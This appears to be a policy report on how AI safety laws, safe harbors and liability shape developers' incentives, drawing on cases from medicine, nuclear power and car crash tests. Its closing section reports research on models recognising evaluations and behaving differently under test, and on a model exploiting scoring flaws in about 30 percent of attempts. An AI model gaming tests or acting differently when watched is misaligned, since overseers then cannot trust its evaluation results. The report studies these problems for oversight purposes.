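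The size of the gain depends on the safeguard. A rule that demands strong protection of model weights costs little to a company that already keeps its weights secret, but it could destroy the business of a rival that publishes them. A testing method that anyone can copy in a week gives its inventor almost no advantage. The inventor also stops standing out once everyone runs the test, much as the leader in Ronnen's model loses profit when the minimum improves its rival's product. A gain of $5 million would have to be net of that loss.

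The major AI developers made it standard practice to publish a safety framework, and California then required it. These developers had little to lose from the rule, which burdened their less forthcoming rivals more, so the experience gives them no strong reason to hide their next safety improvement. A requirement for an expensive safeguard might give them such a reason.

The wording of a rule also determines which companies have to worry that adopting a safeguard will make it mandatory. The FRONTIER Act refers to widely accepted best practices. A safeguard that only one developer uses isn't widely accepted, so the first company to adopt it runs little risk. The second or third runs more, because its decision could turn the practice into a duty. Regulators would have trouble noticing such reluctance, since they would see no evidence of a safeguard that a company never adopted.

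### The motives AI companies have given

Anthropic describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that it can be careful and still compete, and customers and public opinion then push the others to match it. A company that really has this motive should welcome the ratchet, because a law that imposes its practices on everyone achieves what it wanted, and faster. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, a long time in this industry. Once the law has brought the others up to its level, a company that still wants to lead has to go beyond what the law requires.

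A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals or win cautious customers could say the same things, so announcements can't show a company's motive. The changes that developers later made to their frameworks are better evidence.

Companies have made other promises as a substitute for law. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the White House that they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Read literally, these commitments lapse when such regulations take effect, even if the regulations require less. Yet several of the same companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect, and have since agreed to hire outside auditors, which SB 53 doesn't require. So SB 53 didn't stop them from promising more, though they may have done it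 to forestall a federal law.

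## Safe harbors and the reward for stopping at the standard

A record of extra testing helps a developer defend against a claim of carelessness, but it loses most of its value if the developer can win just by showing that it met the legal minimum. A rule that allows this is called a safe harbor. It shields a company from some or all liability if the company meets stated conditions.

American courts don't normally offer a safe harbor to companies that stop at the standard. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey while under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them back to port. Few tugs carried radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that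 "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Courts treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of due care, but a jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. A developer that did everything SB 53 requires could therefore still lose a negligence suit.

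### Four kinds of protection

Legislatures can change this rule to different degrees, and people often call all of the results safe harbors.

| Protection | How it works | What can still go wrong for a company that complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full safe harbor | The company can't be liable for the harms covered | Nothing, for those harms |
| Affirmative defense | The company wins if it raises the defense and proves that it met the conditions | It may fail to prove that it complied |
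| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the company took due care until the other side shows otherwise | The other side may produce strong enough evidence of carelessness |
| Presumption of conformity (EU) | Regulators assume that a company following a recognized standard meets the law | Regulators may find evidence to the contrary, and injured people can still sue |

An affirmative defense can be almost as strong as a full safe harbor, since a company with good records can usually prove that it complied. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, but how much weaker depends on the evidence needed to overcome it. The EU's presumption applies to a company's dealings with regulators, so it protects against fines, while other laws govern claims for compensation.

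### How much safety a defense removes

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, explains why governments use both liability and regulation. A regulator rarely knows how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single minimum that is too low for the most dangerous ones. Liability leads those companies to exceed the minimum, because they pay for the harm they cause. But liability fails when a company can't afford the damages or victims can't prove who hurt them, and the minimum then limits how careless the company can be. In a second article that year, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell warned that if compliance protected companies from liability, none would do more than the rules required.

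A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company that spends s million dollars on safety can expect to cause 100 × e⁻ˢ million dollars of harm. With no spending, expected harm is $100 million, and each additional million spent cuts it by 63 percent. If the company must pay for all the harm, it minimizes its total cost, s + 100 × e⁻ˢ. It stops spending when another dollar of safety prevents only a dollar of harm, at s = ln 100, or about $4.6 million. A legal minimum of $2 million would not change its spending.

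Now suppose that meeting the minimum defeats half of the claims. The company then expects to pay for only half the harm, so it spends ln 50, or 3.9.

| Situation, with a legal minimum of 2 | Safety spending | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full liability | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Compliance defeats half of claims | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Compliance defeats 90% of claims | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Compliance gives certain immunity | 2.0 | 13.5 |
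| Full liability, but the company can pay only 20 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Company can pay only 20, and compliance defeats half of claims | 2.3 | 10.0 |

A compliance defense that succeeds half the time lowers the company's safety spending by only 15 percent, though it doubles expected harm. The company cuts spending to the minimum only when the defense succeeds at least 93 percent of the time. So a legislature can give compliance some weight in court without making the minimum a de facto maximum, but near-certain protection would make it one.

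The last two rows assume that the harm comes from a single accident that would cost $100 million, and that safety spending makes the accident less likely. A company with only $20 million can't lose more than that, so it spends 3.0 on safety even when compliance gives it no defense. It would cut its spending to the minimum if compliance defeated just 63 percent of claims.

Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists this as one reason frontier developers may be too careless despite liability, along with the race for market share and the hope of a government bailout. The leading developers could pay for an accident that did $1 billion in damage, but not for the worst catastrophes. Liability is already a weak reason to guard against those, so a safe harbor removes less of the incentive to be careful, but the company also has fewer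 reasons for caution of any kind.

The example assumes that the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, so negligence law also has a standard at which a company can safely stop. But a court sets that standard after the accident, for one company and one danger. In the example, a well-informed court would require 4.6. A safe harbor replaces that figure with the 2 that the legislature chose in advance for everyone.

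### Evidence from doctors and hospitals

Medicine is the traditional exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. A doctor who follows the profession's customary practice has usually met the legal standard, so custom works much like a safe harbor. States once judged doctors against others in their own area, and many later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) compared how treatment changed in states that switched and in states that didn't.

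After a switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 percent. Doctors moved toward the standard from both sides. If the national rate of an operation were 20 per 100 patients and the gap closed by 40 percent, a state at 30 would come down to 26 and a state at 10 would rise to 14. This is compression, and the states that came down are the best evidence that a legal standard can lead people who were above it to do less.

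But more treatment isn't always safer, and Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health. Some of the doctors who cut back may have been doing unnecessary procedures. The gap also didn't close completely, so doctors kept much of their old practice even though the law no longer supported it.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) later tested full immunity. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their families can. The study used this difference, along with hospital closures that forced patients to go elsewhere, and found suggestive evidence that immunity lowers spending on inpatient care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In the worked example, immunity cut safety spending by more than half. Doctors probably respond less because insurance normally pays the damages and because they have other reasons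 to be careful, such as professional pride and concern for the patient in front of them. AI developers have some of these reasons too, but they will never meet most of the people a catastrophe would hurt.

A safe harbor can also change what kind of safety a company buys. Many state laws require an organization to notify people when it loses their personal data, but make an exception if the data were encrypted. This rewards hospitals for buying encryption software, whatever else they do about security. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied American hospitals and found no evidence that encryption reduced publicized data losses, and found that losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased.

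Hospitals may have relied on encryption and neglected other precautions, although encryption does little to stop an employee who has the password. Hospitals that expected to lose data may also have been quicker to buy the software, which would make it look less effective than it was. More frequent disclosure is unlikely to explain the increase, because the exception should have led hospitals with encryption to publicize fewer losses. The finding suggests that hospitals diverted effort from other precautions to the one the law rewards.

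Several states go further by offering a defense based on a company's whole security program. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company an affirmative defense against some data breach lawsuits if its program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, while Connecticut's law from the same year protects companies only from punitive damages.

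There is little evidence on whether these laws improved security. They took effect at different times, which would suit a difference-in-differences study, but companies with customers in many states can be sued outside Ohio, where the Ohio law's defense may not help them. Their security therefore depends only partly on that law.

### What a legislature can get in return

Supporters of safe harbors argue that ordinary liability is too unpredictable. A developer can't know what a jury will consider reasonable several years from now, so it may take precautions that cost more than they are worth. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) shows that when the standard is vague, a little more care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will blame the company for one. The company may then take more care than preventing accidents alone would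 justify, although a very vague standard can also lead it to take too little. Spending at the military hospitals fell without measurable harm, which fits the argument that some precautions taken to avoid liability are wasteful.

A clear standard removes that excess caution, including the part that is useful. Someone worried about AI catastrophes may want developers to stay overcautious, because the extra caution makes up for damages they could never pay.

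A safe harbor can also raise safety if its conditions are strict enough. In the worked example, a company facing full liability spends 4.6 on safety and expects to pay 1 in damages, for a total of 5.6. It would accept any conditions that cost less than 5.6 in exchange for immunity. A legislature that set the required safety spending at 5 would therefore get more safety than liability alone produces, but it would get much less if it set the requirement at 2.

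A safe harbor's effect on total harm depends on the share of careless companies in the industry. Suppose a laggard with only $5 million to lose spends $1.6 million on safety and expects to pay $1 million in damages, for a total of $2.6 million. It would accept a safe harbor that required $2 million in safety spending. A leader facing full liability would accept the same offer and cut its safety spending from $4.6 million to $2 million. In an industry with one of each, total expected harm would rise from $21 million to $27 million. With three laggards and one leader, it would fall from $61 million to $54 million.

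That argument works only when the standard is voluntary. If the law required every company to spend 2 and gave no immunity, the laggard would rise to 2 and the leader would stay at 4.6. With one of each, expected harm would be only 14.5. Laggards that have to comply anyway don't need a reward, so adding immunity to a mandatory minimum loses the leader's extra safety and gains only the greater certainty.

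### The European Union and Texas

The EU's Code of Practice is the most important example of a voluntary standard with a legal reward. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, describes the reward as a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. But the Act reserves that presumption for harmonized standards, which are technical standards written by official bodies at the EU's request. Until those exist, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The practical benefit is similar, since a signatory can expect fewer questions from the AI Office than a company that invents its own method.

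The Code required more in some respects than the leading developers were already doing. According to Papadatos, no company's framework in July 2025 comprehensively covered all four of the Code's main risks. Anthropic's didn't address harmful manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. A developer that wanted the benefit therefore had to add something, much like the company that accepts conditions costing 5 to escape liability. But signatories still set their own acceptable level of risk, so the Code is more reliable at broadening their work than at making it more rigorous.

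The Code doesn't stop injured people from suing in national courts. For products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. A developer in Europe therefore still has whatever reasons for extra safety those lawsuits provide.

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a defense tied to NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling risks. Lawyers disagree about how far the defense goes. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) lists substantial compliance with the framework as a defense on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defense, which requires a company both to discover the violation itself, for example through a risk review, and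 to substantially comply with a recognized framework.

The wording favors the narrower reading. The passage that DLA Piper (2025) quotes begins with a company that discovers a violation through testing, and its clause on the NIST framework ends with the words "an internal review process," which make sense only as another way of discovering a violation.

If following the framework is enough for the defense, a company can set up the process it describes and stop. If the company must also find the violation itself, the defense rewards it for continuing to look. Under either reading, the defense applies to penalties the state's attorney general seeks under this act. The act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, so the attorney general has to prove a violation first, as Morgan Lewis notes. None of this protects a developer from an ordinary negligence suit, so it gives the developer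 little reason to cut back on preventing catastrophes.

### Liability shields in Illinois and Congress

Illinois considered a much stronger shield in 2026. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

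OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said the required plan was a very weak condition for near-total protection. Anat Lior, also a law professor, said intent and recklessness are unusual tests for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities.

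SB 3444 came close to offering immunity in exchange for almost no safety minimum. A developer could write a modest protocol, and the bill had no means of enforcing it. The EU route was more demanding, but a company that only wanted immunity could choose the easiest option. The immunity covered catastrophes, which customers already give developers little reason to guard against.

The exception for recklessness would have kept some pressure on developers, but it could also have discouraged testing. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so a developer that tested its model and found a serious problem would have to act on it or risk losing the shield. A developer that never ran the test would be harder to prove reckless. Ordinary negligence law avoids this problem because a court can blame a company for a danger it should have discovered.

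SB 3444 stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

A federal shield has made even less progress. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The bill covered AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. The idea was that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can judge when to trust it, so disclosure could partly substitute for liability. That reasoning doesn't extend to catastrophes, whose victims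 have no chance to read a disclosure and decide whether to rely on the tool. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

More recent federal proposals would strengthen liability. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is open-ended, so a company can't satisfy it by completing a fixed list of tasks. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability. One House Democrat has circulated a draft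 that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began as the clearest American attempt to offer immunity in exchange for safety. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would be an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield." The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

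The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presented the bill as a way to reward early action and give developers predictability, rather than letting lawsuits shape the rules. A group of academics and other AI experts also supported the bill, arguing that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency, an important advantage when the technology changes every few months.

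The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the bill offered "near total immunity," so a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers or go beyond the certifier's requirements. They wrote that the bill was "setting a ceiling," or in this report's terms a de facto maximum, by asking developers to do just enough to stay certified.

The shield also covered companies that used a certified product. The staff imagined a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover damages from the company or the developer only by proving intentional misconduct. Such a company would even be better off not investigating, since knowing about a danger might help prove intent.

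The staff's other objection was that certifiers would compete for customers. A developer that wants immunity has no reason to pay for a demanding certifier when a lenient one provides the same protection. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, but the bill didn't explain how the office would monitor the certifiers' work. This threatens the supporters' case because a safe harbor raises safety only if its conditions are strict, and competition would tend to loosen them.

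The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, added that the shield was unnecessary. If a certifier set good standards, a company could already tell a court it had followed them, so the shield would matter mainly when the standards were bad. This is a strong point, but it leaves out the cost of a trial, which a company may want to avoid even if it expects to win.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption protected only developers, and a court that found contrary evidence could reject it. Later amendments removed the presumption too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects summaries of successive versions, shows the presumption only in the earlier ones.

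No liability protection survived in the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself create liability. The statute's approach is close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*.

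SB 53 doesn't contain a liability shield either. It lost liability provisions of its own before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Ordinary negligence law therefore still applies to developers in California, and a developer that meets every state requirement still has a legal reason to do more.

Without the shield, companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit. TechNet, a technology industry group that also opposed the 2025 version, complained in January 2026 that the framework "lacks clear incentives," according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough. An audit is also useful in court, where its quality matters. Under the original bill, a certificate from the most lenient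 organization would have protected a developer as well as any other. But a jury deciding how much an audit is worth can consider what the auditors tested and found, so a company that expects to be sued has some reason to choose a thorough audit.

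## When meeting the listed requirements replaces the pursuit of safety

Checklist compliance means meeting a rule's listed requirements without pursuing the safety they are meant to produce. A company can do this without spending less on safety, so its budget and headcount may look the same as before. A regulator who works from a list may ask only whether the company did what the list says, while a jury can ask what an auditor tested and what the auditor ignored.

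A list of requirements can displace safety when a company moves staff from unlisted work to listed work. Managers may also take a pass as proof that the product is safe and stop looking for other dangers. Or the company may optimize for the test, so that its product does better under test conditions but not much better in use. More money would solve the staffing problem, but it wouldn't help managers who think there is nothing left to find. A company's ability to optimize for a test depends mostly on how well it can predict the test.

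Suppose a developer has 10 safety staff and two dangers to work on, manipulation of users and help with biological weapons. Expected harm from each danger is 100 divided by the number of people working on it. The developer splits its staff evenly, so total expected harm is 20 + 20 = 40. A new law then requires eight people on biological weapons but doesn't cover manipulation. Only two people remain for manipulation, so total expected harm rises to 12.5 + 50 = 62.5, even though the developer complies fully and has laid off nobody.

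The same law would reduce expected harm from about 111 to 62.5 for a developer that had one person on weapons and nine on manipulation. Expected harm would be lowest, at 32.5, for a developer that started with an even split and hired three more people so that five could stay on manipulation.

### Effort that moves to what outsiders can see

Nursing homes are a fairly clear case of diversion. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied a federal program that began to publish scores for some aspects of their care but not others. The published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they seem to have shifted their effort rather than reduced it. They had a commercial reason to do this, because the published scores began to influence which homes families chose. In testimony to a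 Senate committee, Lu (2023) called this "teaching to the test". Similarly, when staffing rules counted all nursing hours equally, homes responded by hiring aides rather than registered nurses.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but an experiment in Chinese factories supports the same conclusion. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, uses more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers, some made while a piece-rate bonus was in effect. The bonus raised output at the expense of quality, which it didn't reward.

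### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to find out why. The commission concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organizations, and that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor.

The commission found a "preoccupation with regulations". The rules had become so complex that the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put immense effort into making sure plants complied with them. The commission wrote, "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." The operators' training, for example, met the NRC's rules, but the commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

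Regulators and engineers had also concentrated on the wrong accidents. They studied the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling-water pipe, and many assumed that a plant that could survive a large break could survive anything smaller. But a large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a smaller failure develops slowly and people have to make the right decisions to control it. At Three Mile Island, a combination of small failures confused the operators. Such combinations are also much more likely than the huge accidents that regulators and engineers had prepared for.

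This is the best-known evidence for false reassurance, but it is the judgment of an inquiry after a single accident. The commission investigated the NRC in depth and took testimony from many witnesses, but it didn't examine the whole industry or compare it with a less regulated one. It also blamed the complacency partly on the industry's record, because years without evidence of harm to the public had turned the belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction. Managers could have drawn the same conclusion from that record under simpler rules or no rules at all.

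The President's Commission recommended strict government standards. It also said that the industry must set and police "its own standards of excellence" because meeting a regulation doesn't guarantee safety.

### Data security in American hospitals

Studies of hospitals can compare safety measures that organizations choose with ones they adopt under legal pressure. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) distinguished proactive spending on data security, made before any breach, from reactive spending, made afterward. Their sample covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years (Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). They used a statistical model to estimate how spending and legal requirements changed how often hospitals suffered breaches.

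In a version of the analysis that measured security by spending, with 3,982 observations, each additional unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4 percent lower rate of breaches. For hospitals under a legal requirement, the reduction was only about 1 percent. A class summary, Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, suggests this may be because hospitals under a mandate try to satisfy it instead of analyzing the threats they face.

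The same table supports a strong counterargument, because a legal requirement was associated with far fewer breaches, about 79 percent fewer for a hospital with no security spending of its own. A law that makes every hospital buy basic protections could produce both results, since another dollar does less good once the worst security holes are closed, even if the hospital cares about security as much as ever. The difference between 4 and 1 percent is also uncertain, as the 95 percent confidence interval for the lost benefit runs from roughly none to more than all of it. Hospitals with and without a legal requirement may also have differed in other ways.

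Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to distinguish hospitals that built security into their routines ("substantive" adopters) from those that adopted it only for show ("symbolic" adopters). They followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, when legislation required a baseline of security spending. Over time, security investments prevented breaches at substantive adopters but not at symbolic ones, which tended to be smaller, older and for-profit.

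If that is right, two hospitals can buy the same software and comply equally well, with very different results. But Angst and colleagues couldn't observe which hospitals had adopted the software only symbolically. They sorted hospitals into two groups, partly by how their risk of a breach changed over the years, and then interpreted one group as the symbolic adopters. A hospital that took security seriously but had too few trained staff could easily end up in that group.

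### Cars built for the crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, publishes crash ratings that influence which cars people buy. The ratings aren't legal requirements, so they show how companies respond to a known test, not to a law. In 2012, IIHS introduced a crash test in which only 25 percent of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating afterward, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

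The institute later took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst case, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) found that such intrusion was the main reason the ratings differed.

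The ratings somewhat exaggerate the gap. Three of the seven vehicles had similar structures on both sides, and one of those lost its good rating mainly because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. Manufacturers also had a sensible reason to start with the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it meant improving more vehicles quickly. The tests compared the two sides of a car with each other, not with older cars, so they don't show that passengers were any worse off than before 2012. It seems more likely that manufacturers limited their improvements to what was tested than that they made cars less safe for passengers.

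A spot check supports the view that the choice of test made the difference. IIHS ran an older crash test, in which 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both cars did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on that side, so companies selling worldwide had to protect both sides.

The gap also closed once IIHS tested for it, adding a passenger-side rating in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars tested that year had a poor or marginal structure. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that five of seven small SUVs in a later round earned good ratings. Mays explained on Cars.com that the institute avoids the problem in roof-strength tests by picking a side at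 random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both.

Companies can also improve their performance for an inspection and then let it drop again. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll data to study nursing homes during their yearly inspection, which usually lasts a few days. On the peak day, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of aides' work. It also admitted 9 percent fewer patients, which raised the number of staff per patient. Staffing returned to normal, or slightly below, the day after the inspection ended.

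The inspections were still informative, even though most homes performed better for inspectors than they usually did. To compare similar patients, Chen and Dillender used the fact that people tend to go to a nearby home, and some happen to live closer to a highly rated one. In 5.6 million cases, patients at homes with above-average ratings were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days, a reduction of about 5 percent. A regulator can learn from a test that companies game, as long as it uses the results to rank them and doesn't treat the results as a measure of everyday performance.

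### Lists that save lives

Checklists have a good reputation in aviation and surgery. In 1935, the prototype of a new Boeing bomber crashed on takeoff because the crew had left a lock on its controls. Army pilots then wrote a checklist to use before flying, and surgeons later adopted the idea. Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that after surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world began using a short checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent.

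These lists work differently from most regulations. Each item is itself a safe act, such as releasing the lock or confirming which patient is on the table, and the list prompts someone to do it when it matters. Experts can easily forget a routine step, so the list adds to their skill without replacing their judgment about everything else.

Requiring a checklist may not have the same effect. Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on how often they used surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that the surgical death rate at 101 hospitals there fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Deaths were already rare, which left less room for improvement. But a hospital can also report the same rate of checklist use even if its surgical teams barely listen.

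Publishing results instead of procedures makes it harder for meeting requirements to replace the pursuit of safety. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, reports that after New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, the rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992, adjusted for how sick patients were. It fell among the best third of providers as well as the worst. Better surgical technique could account for some of this, and doctors can improve their figures by turning away risky patients. Still, the best providers didn't stop improving once they had good scores. AI regulators can't use this approach for catastrophes, because they can't wait for enough disasters to calculate a rate.

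### Rules that require a plan

One response to the weakness of lists is to make each company write its own. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three points where a rule can intervene. It can specify what a company does, such as installing a certain filter, or the result, such as how much pollution leaves the factory. It can also require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, which is management-based regulation.

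Meat processors in the United States have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant has to trace its production from start to finish, identify the hazards, and pick the points where it can control them. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do if something goes wrong. Suppose a sausage plant chooses cooking as one of these points and sets a minimum temperature of 71°C. Workers record the temperature every hour and hold back any batch that falls short. The government doesn't have to approve the plan first, but its inspectors can read the plan and records and take their own samples.

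Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators have trouble measuring results. Companies know their own risks better than the government does, can look for cheaper or better solutions, and may follow rules more willingly if they wrote them. There is evidence that the approach can work. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants during a period when 14 states began requiring plants to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Plants under these rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants, though the rules didn't require any reduction.

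But a plan can become mere paperwork. Suppose the sausage plant buys a new oven with a cold corner, and the thermometer still hangs in the middle. Workers fill in the log every hour, and every reading is above 71°C. An inspector who reads the log will find nothing wrong, though testing a sausage from the corner might reveal the problem. The original plan was valuable because someone had walked through the plant and thought about what could go wrong. A compliance officer can keep the document in order by changing its date each year, even if no one does that anymore.

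Regulators can catch a plan that has become a formality if they can measure the results themselves, as they can with bacteria in meat or, to some extent, chemicals from a factory. But they most need management-based rules where results are hard to measure, which is also where they will have the most trouble noticing the problem.

### What officials can check at an AI developer

The state AI laws are mostly management-based, since each developer decides what goes into its framework. In practice, officials can check documents, the results of particular evaluations, and incident reports. Developers can end up pursuing any of these instead of the safety it is meant to indicate, and the way this happens differs for each.

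A document can cover every required subject and leave out the reasoning that would make it useful. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks often didn't explain why a company had chosen a particular threshold, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also vague about whether the people responsible would get enough resources, or didn't mention it. The comparison dates from October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't cause these gaps. But a developer could probably describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects without fixing most of them.

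The frameworks did contain some things that general standards lacked, such as specific triggers for testing a model. The standards were abstract and were updated only every few years. A law that replaced the frameworks with an established standard might therefore improve the documentation but reduce protection.

A developer can hire compliance staff to write these documents and save its safety researchers time. But a framework is more likely to become a formality if the people who write it don't do the safety work.

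Evaluations are harder to fake than documents, but a developer that knows which test it must pass can prepare for it. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring software, and a vendor could tune its product to the measure the auditors use. A frontier AI developer could train a model to refuse the kinds of weapons questions that appear in a required test, while the model still gives useful answers to slightly different ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers who see a failed test naturally fix what failed.

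The model itself may also behave differently during a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the evaluation about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave well in the test and badly afterward, much as a nursing home adds staff for an inspection. Models also exploit flaws in scoring. The evaluator METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. Developers have since replaced both models, but the newer ones are more capable. If nobody checks a required evaluation for these problems, a model could pass it with a score that means very little.

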